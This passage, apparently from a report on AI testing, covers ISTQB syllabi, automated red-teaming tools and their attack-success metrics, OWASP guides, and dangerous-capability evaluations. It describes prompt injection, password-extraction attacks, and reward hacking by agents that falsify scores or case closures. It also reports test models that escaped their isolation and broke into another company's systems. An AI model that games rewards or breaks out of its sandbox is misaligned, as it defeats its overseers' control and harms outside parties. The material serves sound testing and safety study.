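The tables give testers something definite to do, and the sections behind them can be practical. For labels, the writers recommend measuring how far the people who apply them agree. Suppose the two clerks agree on 92% of 500 loans. That sounds high, but if each clerk marks 90% of the loans as repaid, they would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, one of the measures in the syllabus, allows for this:

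kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the clerks, this gives (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The score might be low because nobody told the clerks how to mark a loan that a customer repaid two years late.

ISTQB covers bias more fully than any other harm to people. It lists seven ways to look for bias, from reviewing how engineers collected the data to an experiment it calls disparate impact analysis. This experiment works like the metamorphic test for district bias, except that the tester changes the applicant's gender and applies a statistical test to many pairs of answers. ISTQB usefully warns that unrealistic applications may cause errors that look like bias. Another of the seven methods requires a dataset already known to be unbiased, which repeats advice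 from the 2020 ISO/IEC report that the Johner Institute had criticised.

Sorting risks by their origin works best when something has gone wrong in the data, the model or the tools, and less well for misuse. A fraudster might use the bank's chatbot to write convincing letters to its customers while every part of the system worked as its engineers intended. The introduction to generative AI covers deepfakes, misinformation and fraud, but the three areas of risk include no separate place for misuse, so the tester has to treat it as a kind of harmful output from the model. Red teaming is the only test the model table lists for each of harmful outputs, security vulnerabilities, safety vulnerabilities and privacy violations.

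### Safety as a property of machines

In their section on safety, the writers discuss systems that could injure people or damage property or the environment. They explain five reasons why AI makes such systems harder to test:

- Engineers often start with vague goals and let the training data fill in the details, so a tester cannot trace each requirement to the part of the system that meets it.
- The system is often non-deterministic, and slight differences in its input can also change its behaviour.
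- A system that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour that testers approved.
- People often cannot tell why the system made a decision.
- The established safety standards for machinery and vehicles do not yet cover AI, and some prohibit its use.

The sample exam has one question on this section, worth one point. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues ask which of four statements best describes a key challenge of using AI in safety-related systems. The syllabus supports the statement that non-determinism and self-learning can make a system unpredictable as it diverges from the version that was tested. The other three, such as the claim that requirements are too detailed, contradict the syllabus or common sense, so a candidate who has read the section once should answer correctly.

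There are also three examples of acceptance criteria for safety, which involve a car's steering, the control system of a nuclear power plant and a monitor that must correct dangerous control signals within 0.15 seconds. All three concern machines that could physically hurt someone. The same table includes a chatbot that must refuse to promote violence or self-harm, with a 95% pass mark, but lists it under "societal and ethical risk mitigation".

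For safety-critical systems, the syllabus offers a statistical rule. If the requirement is 99% reliability with 95% confidence, the tester must run 299 tests, and the system must pass them all. The arithmetic is short. A system that fails 1% of the time passes a single test with probability 0.99, so its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

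An unreliable system would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. With 298 tests, the chance would be slightly above 5%.

A less demanding example in the syllabus sets a target of 98% accuracy, with a margin of error of four percentage points at 95% confidence. Before testing, nobody knows the true accuracy, so the tester assumes the value that creates the most uncertainty, which is 50%:

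*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.04² ≈ 600.25

The tester rounds this up to 601 tests, of which the system must pass at least 589. If the system reaches 98%, the actual margin shrinks to about 1.1 points, so testers who analyse results as they arrive can often stop early. Candidates have to understand how more tests produce a narrower margin or greater confidence, though they don't have to do these calculations in the exam. The sample exam includes a question on this relationship.

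Both calculations depend on choosing tests that represent real use. A random sample of journeys can estimate how often a car misreads a road sign. But a random sample of questions would probably miss the one in a million that makes a chatbot explain how to poison someone, so red teamers choose their questions deliberately.

### Red teaming as a fault attack

Version 2.0 adds red teaming in section 4.2.2. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues define it as a systematic "form of fault attack" that probes an AI system for harmful capabilities, particularly in its outputs. The term "fault attack" comes from conventional software testing. In the Foundation syllabus, Cerquozzi and colleagues present fault attacks as a methodical way of guessing errors. The tester lists likely errors, defects and failures, then designs tests to expose them. For the bank's web form, the list might include blank fields, negative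 incomes and impossible dates of birth.

No tester could write such a list for a chatbot, because its answer depends on the user's question, hidden instructions from the developer, settings that control how random the output is, and everything said earlier in the conversation. This is called the "input explosion problem". Red teamers may therefore explore freely as well as use checklists, and change each prompt in response to the last answer. Conversations of 15 to 20 turns are typical. This kind of testing is broader than the fault attack of the Foundation syllabus, and closer to what AI safety researchers mean by red teaming.

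The harms are broader too. The writers' examples include privacy violations, racist views and guidance on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The writers also distinguish red teaming for security from red teaming for safety. Security red teamers tend to use malicious inputs, such as instructions hidden in a document that the chatbot reads. Safety red teamers often look for harm in ordinary use, such as dangerous medical advice to someone who asked in good faith.

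The procedure has five steps. For the bank's chatbot, it might go like this:

1. The bank assembles a diverse team, perhaps a security engineer, a debt adviser, a loan officer and someone who speaks Welsh.
2. It gives them access to the chatbot in a safe test environment, with invented customer records.
3. The team prompts the chatbot to find vulnerabilities. The debt adviser, posing as a desperate customer, gradually persuades it to recommend a second loan to pay off the first.
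4. The team analyses the failures and finds that the chatbot gives worse advice when customers describe an emergency.
5. The team turns these conversations into a dataset, which engineers use to improve the chatbot.

The recommended time for red teaming is before release, once the developers have finished their own initial quality checks. A company can extend the testing by recruiting a crowd to write prompts, or by having one language model generate attacks while another checks the answers. After release, a "blue team" uses what the red team learned to monitor the system and filter its inputs.

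This procedure is sensible for the debt adviser's discovery, because the bank can recognise the bad advice and correct it, but it is incomplete for the biological weapon in the list of examples. A tester without training in biology cannot tell whether the chatbot's instructions would work, and the syllabus doesn't explain who should judge them. None of the five steps covers how severe a failure is, when the team has searched enough or what to do if engineers cannot fix the problem. The last step assumes that the company will improve the system and continue.

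Red teaming is one of the four skills candidates must be able to apply, so a question on it is worth two points instead of one. In the sample exam, a company plans to release a tool that drafts legal documents. Its security team wants to focus on prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the tool's input. Its compliance team wants to look for bias in the legal advice, and its developers want to wait until the tool is live. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues offer four strategies, and the one that agrees with the syllabus is to test for both security problems and bias before release.

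The question tests a sound principle that companies in a hurry need reminding of, but a candidate can answer it without ever having attacked a chatbot. ISTQB's definition of "apply" allows this, because it covers choosing the right procedure as well as carrying it out. None of the course's eight compulsory exercises involves red teaming, though trainers can add one that does. In the only compulsory exercise with a language model, trainees check how well it writes boundary tests, such as the ones for applicants who earn £29,999 and £30,000.

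In the sample exam, the two questions on safety and red teaming are worth three of the 44 points. A candidate who got both wrong could still score 41, well above the pass mark of 29. The same is true of most single topics in a broad exam, but an employer who hires a certified tester to red team a model should know that the tester could have passed without answering either question correctly.

### Reward hacking, from a lesson to a line in a table

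Version 1.0 taught no red teaming, but it had a section on side effects and reward hacking. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues took the section's material directly from AI safety research, citing and quoting the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

One example of a side effect is a self-driving car told to travel as safely and economically as possible. It does so, but drives so slowly that the passengers become extremely annoyed. An example of reward hacking is an AI system that is supposed to learn an arcade game by aiming for the highest score, but edits the record where the game stores the score instead of playing. In the paper's words, such a solution "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Candidates had to be able to explain how both problems occur.

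A later chapter explained how to look for each. To detect reward hacking, the tester measures success differently from the system under test. With the bank's debt-collection agent, the tester would count payments into the bank's account instead of relying on the number of cases the agent had marked as closed. If closures rose while payments stayed flat, the agent would probably be gaming its reward. The method works as long as the agent cannot also manipulate the second measure.

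To test for side effects, the tester lists harmful ones that seem possible and tries to trigger them. This is less reliable, because the tester will find a side effect, such as the agent making phone calls at 3 a.m., only if someone thought to list it.

Version 2.0 removes the section, its learning objective and the reference to the 2016 paper. Neither side effects nor reward hacking appears in the contents list or the index, but the table of model risks still has a row for each, and the glossary still defines reward hacking. The table pairs the two risks with "side-effects testing" and "reward hacking testing", but no section explains how to do either. Several other tests in the table also lack a section, but anyone with a Foundation certificate will know many of them, such as regression testing, but not reward hacking testing. An examiner could still ask candidates to match the risk to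 its test, but they could answer from the test's name alone.

The release notes give no specific reason for the change, but they mention consolidating the quality characteristics. Version 1.0 used its own list of characteristics, including autonomy, ethics and side effects. Version 2.0 adopted the list in ISO/IEC 25059, which has no entry for side effects or reward hacking. The material on these topics may have been dropped because it didn't fit the new list. ISO/IEC's own documents changed in a similar way between 2020 and 2025.

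Version 2.0 also dropped other material on AI systems that act for themselves. Version 1.0 taught testers to check whether an autonomous system hands control back to a person when it should, and whether it asks for help when it doesn't need to. It also warned that a system that keeps learning must stay "aligned with human values". Version 2.0 covers how well people can control a system, such as how quickly a supervisor can take over a drone. It has one sentence describing AI agents that plan and act independently, and no section on testing them.

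Little teaching time was lost, because version 1.0 gave side effects and reward hacking only a few paragraphs. Candidates now learn about red teaming, and the syllabus mentions weapons guidance for the first time as something a tester might look for. But a red team that follows section 4.2.2 mostly looks for bad answers to its prompts. An agent that cheats on its task may give acceptable answers, so the tester has to compare what the agent reported with what it did. Version 1.0 contained the beginnings of that test, and ISTQB removed them as companies were starting to give agents real work.

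### Frontier AI as narrow AI

The syllabus also gives a confused account of what kind of system a tester tests. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues divide AI into narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, general AI, which could do most intellectual tasks that a human can, and super AI, which would surpass human intelligence. They class every system now in use as narrow. This includes frontier AI, their term for the most advanced models, which they describe as "task-specific".

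The glossary of the same syllabus defines frontier AI as a general-purpose system and narrow AI as AI that focuses on "a single well-defined task", so a system cannot be both. It also requires frontier AI to exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced systems, which means no existing system can qualify.

The glossary is right about "general-purpose". In late 2026, a single leading model can write large programs, prove new theorems, translate between languages and answer medical questions without retraining. The example given of narrow AI, a face-recognition system that cannot translate unless engineers retrain it, does not fit a modern chatbot. The claim that no current system has general intelligence is easier to defend, since people still disagree about what that would require. But a model can fall short of general intelligence without being narrow, and none of the three categories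 covers such a model.

The mistake could affect a tester's work. A tester of a narrow system can start from its purpose. A program that reads road signs might misread one, but it won't help anyone write a computer virus. With a general-purpose model, the company's intended use is a poor guide to what the model can do. The bank's chatbot may run on a model with extensive chemistry knowledge, though its requirements don't mention chemistry. A tester who considers it a loan-advice system has little reason to test for that knowledge. The section on red teaming would correct this impression, but the sample exam reinforces it. In one question, candidates must choose two true statements about the types of AI, and an option that matches the syllabus begins "Narrow AI is the current state of AI".

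The ISTQB syllabus mentions existential risk once, noting that many people believe super AI would threaten humanity's existence. Because it links this risk only to a kind of system that does not exist, the syllabus gives testers no reason to look for early signs of the risk in existing systems.

### Using generative AI to test other software

ISTQB's other AI certificate instead prepares testers to use language models as tools. The longest chapter of its syllabus, *Certified Tester Specialist Level Testing with Generative AI (CT-GenAI) Syllabus* (Ahmad, Bazzana and colleagues, 2025), takes 365 minutes and covers writing prompts for tasks such as designing tests and reporting progress. Another chapter, at 160 minutes, covers managing the risks of using the models this way.

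That chapter starts with hallucinations, reasoning errors and biases, and also covers privacy, security, energy use and regulation. AI safety researchers study several of the same problems, but here the concern is the quality of the test work. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to write tests for the bank's original loan program. The chatbot might make any of these mistakes:

- **Hallucination:** it invents a rule that nobody over 70 can borrow, and the tester reports a defect that does not exist.
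- **Reasoning error:** it reads "at least £30,000" correctly but expects the program to refuse someone who earns exactly that amount.
- **Bias:** it creates 200 imaginary applicants, nearly all of them salaried workers in large cities, so nobody notices how the program treats farmers.

In each case, the immediate harm is to the test. The tester can compare the chatbot's suggestions with the bank's written rule and discard the bad ones. A mistake harms a customer only if the tester misses it and a defect stays in the loan program as a result. This makes the risks in Ahmad and colleagues' syllabus easier to manage than those of a chatbot that talks to the public, where a hallucination can reach a customer immediately. The CT-GenAI course teaches a company's staff to use AI more carefully, but it does not train them to test whether an AI product is safe.

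The two certificates overlap when testers use one AI system to judge another. In the CT-AI syllabus, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues suggest that a second generative model can often decide whether a test has passed, but warn that it may reproduce similar biases or errors. If the model that checks a red team's results shares a blind spot with the chatbot under attack, it may mark a dangerous answer as harmless. This testing mistake becomes a safety problem because the company will believe that the chatbot refused.

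## How vendors' red-teaming tools define and score failure

A red team that followed ISTQB's five steps by hand would spend much of its time typing prompts and reading answers. Microsoft, NVIDIA and several smaller companies offer tools that automate this work. A tool sends a chatbot dozens or thousands of hostile prompts, judges the answers and produces a report, often with a single percentage at the top. That percentage depends on a definition of failure chosen in advance, often by the toolmaker.

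### The case for automated testing

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by January 2025. The team could no longer check so many products for so many kinds of harm entirely by hand, so it wrote software to help.

Chatbots also change often. The bank might rewrite its chatbot's hidden instructions in March, and the supplier might update the underlying model in April. Either change could undo a fix that a red team checked in February.

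To cope with frequent code changes, software companies automatically test each one and can block it if a test fails. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* argued for handling AI safety the same way. Engineers use RAMPART, a free tool, to write safety tests for AI agents and run them alongside their ordinary tests. Microsoft wants safety to become "a continuous engineering discipline", in which engineers treat an unsafe action like any other bug. Its companion tool, Clarity, prompts a team with questions about its plans before anyone writes code, because Microsoft finds that the most expensive safety failures usually begin as design mistakes.

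When the debt adviser discovers that the bank's chatbot would recommend a second loan, an engineer turns the conversation into a test that runs after every change. If a new model brings the bad advice back, the bank finds out before releasing it. Automation is better for this job because a human team could hardly repeat every past discovery before every release.

An AI agent may behave differently each time, so RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a rule such as "safe in at least 80 percent of runs". Microsoft gives this figure as an example, but an engineer has to choose the threshold and can set a stricter one. An agent that barely met the 80 percent threshold would act unsafely in about 200 of every 1,000 similar cases. The bank might tolerate that failure rate for clumsy wording, but not for sending one customer's account details to another.

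### Targets, prompts, scorers and reports

Most red-teaming tools have four parts: a target to test, a source of prompts, a scorer to judge the answers and a report. Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, for specialists who want to combine these parts themselves. The AI Red Teaming Agent packages PyRIT for customers of Microsoft's cloud platform, Foundry. NVIDIA's garak is a free scanner with a large collection of ready-made tests.

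| Part | PyRIT | AI Red Teaming Agent | garak |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | Target | Target | Generator |
| Source of prompts | Datasets, or a model that writes prompts | Microsoft's prepared prompts, or the customer's own | Probes |
| Judge | Scorer | Microsoft's safety evaluators | Detector |
| Record | Memory | Scorecard | Logs and a summary page |

*PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes two further components. Converters change the form of a prompt before the tool sends it, and orchestrators combine all the parts into a test. A simple orchestrator sends a list of prompts and collects the answers, while a complex one may use several AI models to revise the prompts over a long conversation. PyRIT's memory keeps the original and converted versions of each prompt, so another tester can see what happened.

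The scorer can be a fixed rule, a conventional machine learning model or a generative model. It may return true or false, a category of harm, or a number on a scale such as 1 to 100. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tested the system on Gandalf, a chatbot game with ten levels in which players try to extract a password. GPT-4o, acting as the attacker, obtained the passwords for the first four levels. Gandalf is a convenient target because a password is either right or wrong, which gives the scorer a clear test oracle. Scoring whether a chatbot's debt advice is harmful is harder because there is no such definite answer to check against.

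In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their tool to a network scanner, which sends messages to computers and analyses the replies. Each garak probe looks for one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts. Some detectors then search the answers for fixed words. If the bank wrote a detector for "guaranteed approval", the detector would miss "we can't turn you down". Other detectors use machine learning to recognise a kind of answer, such as a toxic one, however the chatbot words it.

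Derczynski and colleagues trained a small model to provoke toxic replies and tested it on seven other models. A classifier scored each reply, and the researchers counted any score above 0.5 as toxic. The toxicity rates ranged from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, with the more capable GPT-4 at 2.9%. A cut-off of 0.8 could have produced lower rates from the same replies.

These tools have more trouble with agents, which may take dozens of steps before anything goes wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, an outside assessment from June 2026, praises PyRIT's automation, scoring and record-keeping but finds limits in how well it tracks an agent's state and analyses behaviour over long periods.

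### The attack success rate

The percentage at the top of the report is usually the attack success rate. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, a guide for customers, calls it the key metric for assessing a system's risk:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ all attacks × 100%

If 3 of 40 attacks succeed, the attack success rate is 7.5%, and a lower rate is better. Other toolmakers use the same calculation under different names. For example, the "risk score" in Lakera's *Attack Coverage* is the number of harmful evaluations divided by the total. A basic scan with Lakera's tool covers 23 objectives unless the tester chooses others.

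The formula does not define a successful attack. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing AI agents, scores each attack and counts a score of 0.3 or higher as a breach. At 0.3, the agent has engaged with the request or leaked part of an answer without fully doing what the attacker wanted. The developers set the threshold low to catch near misses, and suggest 0.7 for testers who want to count only substantial failures.

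Suppose a red-teaming tool runs 40 attacks to get a customer's address out of the bank's chatbot. The score is below 0.3 in 32 of them, between 0.3 and 0.7 in six, and above 0.7 in two. With the default threshold, the attack success rate is 8 ÷ 40, or 20%. With the higher threshold, it is 2 ÷ 40, or 5%. Both figures are correct, but a manager's decision about release may depend on which one they see.

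The rate also depends on the system around the model. A developer writing for Microsoft scanned a shopping application running on three models in turn and got rates of 0%, 2% and 12.5%. The model that scored 0% ran on Microsoft's service, where a content filter blocked many of the attacks. That result is useful to someone who plans to run the application with the filter, but it doesn't show how the model would behave without it.

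### A bank's chatbot goes through a scan

To scan the bank's customer chatbot, a tester connects it to Microsoft's agent and accepts the 2025 default settings documented in Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*.

The scan covers four categories of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The agent sends the chatbot ten prompts in each category as direct, undisguised requests. Microsoft's evaluators then judge the answers. In this example they mark two of the 40 attacks as successful, so the scorecard shows an attack success rate of 5%.

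The tester reads the two answers marked as successful attacks. In one, the chatbot responded dangerously to a prompt about self-harm. In the other, it repeated an insult only to explain why it would not use the word, so the evaluator was wrong to mark the attack as successful. The corrected rate is 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%. Microsoft warns of such false positives and recommends reviewing results before acting on them. But a tester who reviews only the attacks marked as successful will miss any harmful answers among the other 38.

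By pressing "run", the tester has also accepted several decisions that somebody at Microsoft made:

| Decision | Setting | What the bank has not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms to look for | Four kinds of offensive or dangerous content | Bad debt advice and leaked customer records |
| How many prompts to send | Ten in each category | Failures too rare to appear in ten attempts |
| How hard to try | Direct requests only | Attackers who disguise what they want |
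| How long to talk | One message at a time | Advice that gets worse during a conversation |
| Who judges the answers | Microsoft's evaluators | Harm that the evaluators fail to recognise |

The defaults are a reasonable way to begin. Microsoft describes direct requests as the most naive method and recommends trying them before anything harder. The tester can then add the default sets of disguised attacks, which send each of the 40 prompts in five more versions, for a total of 240 attacks. If 22 of the 200 new attacks succeed, in addition to the original 2, the scorecard will show 24 ÷ 240, or 10%, twice the original 5% for the same chatbot.

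According to Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming*, testing over several messages routinely adds 70–90% more successful attacks. The 2025 version of Microsoft's agent did not support multi-message testing, although Microsoft later added it for some tests. Going beyond the defaults also costs money, because Microsoft (2025) bills customers by how much they use the evaluators.

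The four categories are harder to change. Microsoft lets customers supply their own prompts, but in this version each prompt must belong to an existing category, because the evaluators can score only those. The debt adviser's prompt about a second loan doesn't fit any of them, so the bank could run the maximum of 100 prompts in every category, get a rate of 0% and still have a chatbot that drives its poorest customers further into debt.

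Microsoft's guide now also lists tests for whether agents leak sensitive data, fail to follow the assigned task, or take prohibited actions. The test for leaks looks for text in a recognisable format, so it could catch an account number but might miss a sentence revealing that a customer is bankrupt. The tests for leaks and prohibited actions both use single messages in English, so a bank with Welsh-speaking customers would need other tests as well.

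### Failure as a breach of policy

The customer helps define failure for prohibited actions. Microsoft's tool drafts a list of things the agent must not do, and the customer must review and confirm it before the test. A bank might decide that its agent can explain a loan but must get a person's approval before transferring money. An attack succeeds if it gets the agent to break one of these rules.

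Derczynski and colleagues argue that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode." They write that getting offensive text out of a model with no policy against it may be bad form, but is not a security issue.

This makes sense for many products. A novelist may need a writing assistant that can describe a murder, but a bank doesn't need a chatbot that can. A fixed list of forbidden content would be too strict for the novelist or too lax for the bank. Promptfoo, which makes another popular testing tool, also advises customers to always add policies for their own company and industry.

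The approach works less well when a harm falls on someone outside the company. If the bank has no policy on fraud, a chatbot that writes a convincing begging letter for a swindler breaks no rule, but the recipient may still lose their savings. ISO/IEC's procedure has the same gap because it names no harm that every tester must consider. A tool can make the gap harder to notice, because a long report showing no failures looks thorough.

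### OWASP's testing guides

A bank that doesn't want to rely on one vendor's defaults can turn to OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. One of its best-known documents on AI lists the ten main risks in applications that use language models, and OWASP (2026) has released a new edition. Garak can group its results by an earlier edition of this list or by other lists. Derczynski and colleagues warn that different groupings produce different headline results, so the choice of grouping affects which problems a manager notices.

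OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends testing the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and behaviour at runtime. For the bank, this means examining the model's answers, the filters around the chatbot, the servers it runs on and what happens when customers use it. According to Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming*, the guide considers risks from the perspectives of security for the operator, and safety and trust for users, but the victim of the begging letter is neither an operator nor a user.

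The AI Testing Guide, published that November, covers more than security (OWASP, 2025). It offers repeatable tests for a system's application, model, infrastructure and data layers. The failures it lists include bias, made-up answers, unsafe autonomy and "misalignment with user intent or organizational policies". The last is closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than anything in the default scan, although it is again defined by what the system's users and owners want.

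OWASP calls this guide a standard, though it did not go through a process like ISO's national votes. Two volunteers began drafting it in April 2025, others commented, and version 1 appeared seven months later, while ISO/IEC allow up to 36 months. The faster process makes it easier for OWASP to keep up with new kinds of failure, but ISO/IEC's gives more people a formal chance to object.

A newer OWASP document, the GenAI Red Teaming Manual, was open for public comment in July 2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, describes eight phases, from planning to repair. The manual's measures include the attack success rate, but also two that check the scorer:

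- **Recall** is the share of real failures that the scorer catches.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as failures.

Suppose the bank's tester now reads all 40 answers from the first scan and finds that three were harmful. The scorer had marked only one of those three as a failure, so its recall was 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. It had also marked one of the 37 harmless answers as a failure, a false-positive rate of 2.7%. The true attack success rate was 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. The tool had reported 5%, and checking only the marked answers had lowered that to 2.5%, which was further from the true rate.

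Security companies have an interest in such guidance because they benefit when more customers decide they need red teaming. One of NeuralTrust's attack methods appears in the manual's appendix, and OWASP lists companies such as F5 and WitnessAI among the project's sponsors. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* offers criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor. The companies also bring experience that volunteers alone might lack, as trainers do at ISTQB.

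### Red teaming and benchmarking

Microsoft's red team believes that automation cannot replace human judgement, because assessing some answers requires expert knowledge, an understanding of another culture or emotional intelligence. An automated scorer may detect insults easily but be less reliable at judging whether a chatbot has responded well to a customer close to despair. People also have to decide which harms deserve attention.

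The team also distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark tests every system with the same questions so that people can compare the scores. Benchmarks work for harms already defined, while a red team looks for new harms and problems specific to a product. Derczynski and colleagues agree, writing that it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark because each user can configure the tool differently.

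The distinction is harder to maintain once a tool reports a percentage. Microsoft suggests using its agent to pick the safest underlying model for a product and to help decide whether a system is ready for release. Both uses compare the attack success rate with another model's rate or with an acceptable limit, which is effectively benchmarking. Microsoft adds that the most effective strategies use tools to find possible risks and experts to analyse them. Customers who buy a tool because they have no experts may find that advice difficult to follow.

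MLCommons, an industry consortium, built its *AILuminate* benchmark explicitly to compare systems. It sorts harms into hazard categories, tests systems with hidden prompts, uses AI models as judges and reports the results as grades. The hidden prompts address a problem that Derczynski and colleagues call dataset rot. When developers know the questions, they can fix those particular answers, and scores rise even if the system handles similar questions no better. Hiding the prompts makes this harder, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the quality of the questions.

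Grades are easier for a buyer to understand than a table of percentages, and fixed categories stop each company from choosing the harms on which it does best. But someone still has to decide which hazards to include, when an answer breaks the rules and where to draw the line between grades. Because the judges are models, shared blind spots are again a problem.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of MLCommons' 2024 safety benchmark, version 0.5, identified problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on its later benchmark, *AILuminate*, to solve them, and many more problems came to light in the following months. The project deserves credit for being open about these faults, and few sellers of testing tools publish a comparable list.

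The developers are not wholly independent of the companies whose models they may test. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) lists authors from NVIDIA, Meta and Google DeepMind, as well as universities, the research institute RAND and the European Commission's AI Office. A broad group makes it harder for any one company to bias the test in its own favour, but offers less protection against a blind spot that most of the industry shares.

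### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo began as a side project of Ian Webster, who led a team working on language models at the chat company Discord. Its software simulates a hostile user, records which attacks succeed and uses the results to refine the next ones. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo write that more than 350,000 developers had used it and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 companies relied on it.

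On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms. The purchase was still subject to the usual closing conditions, but Promptfoo has since described itself as part of OpenAI on its code repository page.

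OpenAI's customers may well benefit, because many businesses never test their agents, and more of them will if the tests come with the platform. Webster and D'Angelo also expect access to OpenAI's research to improve the product.

Promptfoo is less independent now that OpenAI owns it. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* notes that developers adopted the tool on the understanding that it belonged to their community rather than to any one vendor. People use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic, Google and others, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests run by default, how strict the scoring is and how soon new kinds of attack are added.

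The founders have promised to keep supporting many providers' models, and the software remains open source under the permissive MIT licence. Anyone can inspect the code, and if OpenAI weakened a test, other developers could publish a version that restored it. This protects against obvious tampering but is weaker against neglect, because a test that nobody has written leaves no trace in the code. Outsiders could write such a test, but they would have to notice that it was missing and find the time and money to maintain it.

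Promptfoo's position is now more like that of its main rivals. Microsoft makes several of the tools described above and also sells access to AI models, while NVIDIA maintains garak and sells the chips most AI companies depend on. The bank can reduce its dependence on any one company by running two tools from different companies and adding its own prompts. If it needs evidence that will convince a regulator or a sceptical customer, someone with no stake in the model should also choose the tests and read the answers.

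## How AI safety researchers test for danger

AI safety researchers want to know the worst that a model could do, either when used by someone determined to cause harm or when acting on its own. A vendor's tool measures how often a chatbot gives bad answers to a set of prompts, but these researchers don't think a low failure rate can establish how much harm the model could do.

If 100 million people use a model and one in a million of them wants help with a biological weapon, 100 people want that help. If the model's safeguards stop 99 of them, the attack success rate is 1%, which would look excellent on a scorecard, but one person still gets the help. A 1% failure rate is more tolerable for the bank's chatbot, because the bank can apologise for clumsy advice and put things right, which nobody can do after an epidemic.

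Researchers first measure the model's ability. If specialists with every advantage can't get useful help from it, a novice with a clever prompt probably won't either, even if the safeguards fail. If the specialists succeed, safety depends on safeguards that users may bypass or someone who steals the model may remove.

This approach also suits harms that have never happened, whose likelihood a risk-based tester could only guess. Safety researchers break the harm into steps, test which steps a model makes easier, and use the results to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer has to give positive reasons to believe the risk is low. Finding no problem counts as a reason only if the testing was thorough enough to have found one.

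### One evaluation, from threat model to decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The model's developer runs the evaluation or invites outsiders to run it, because a customer such as the bank can't switch off the model's safeguards or test it before release. These evaluations often cover biological weapons.

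The work starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how. For example, someone with little laboratory experience might want to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The testers list the stages, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, and look for the ones where a novice would normally get stuck. An AI model that can work out why the novice's cells keep dying might help a lot, whereas one that only repeats a textbook adds little.

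The developer also sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it will delay a release, add safeguards or take some other step. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated their plans for managing such risks, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts. A threshold like "meaningful help to novices" needs a number before anyone can test it. Suppose the developer decides that a model reaches the threshold if it at least doubles the share of novices who complete the work. Experts have not agreed on a figure, so another developer might choose a factor of five.

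Next comes elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. The testers improve their prompts, give the model software tools and more computing time, and let it try again when it fails. Repetition alone makes a large difference. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A benchmark that allowed one attempt would show a 10% success rate, but someone who tried 20 times and could recognise the right answer would have an 88% chance of getting it.

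Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. METR had limited time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has also pointed out that better software around a weaker model can let it outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

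Strong elicitation can itself be dangerous. OpenAI admits in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that models it was testing for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The testers then compare the results with a baseline, usually what similar people can do without the model. If 60% of novices complete a task with AI and 55% complete it with a search engine, the AI adds only five percentage points. Researchers call this difference uplift.

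The last step is deciding whether and how to release the model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added safeguards before releasing the models, without waiting for proof that the models would help. An ordinary acceptance criterion doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because a system either meets it or doesn't.

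### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most tests of a model's biological ability use written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a randomised controlled trial in a real laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, could each attend 39 four-hour sessions.

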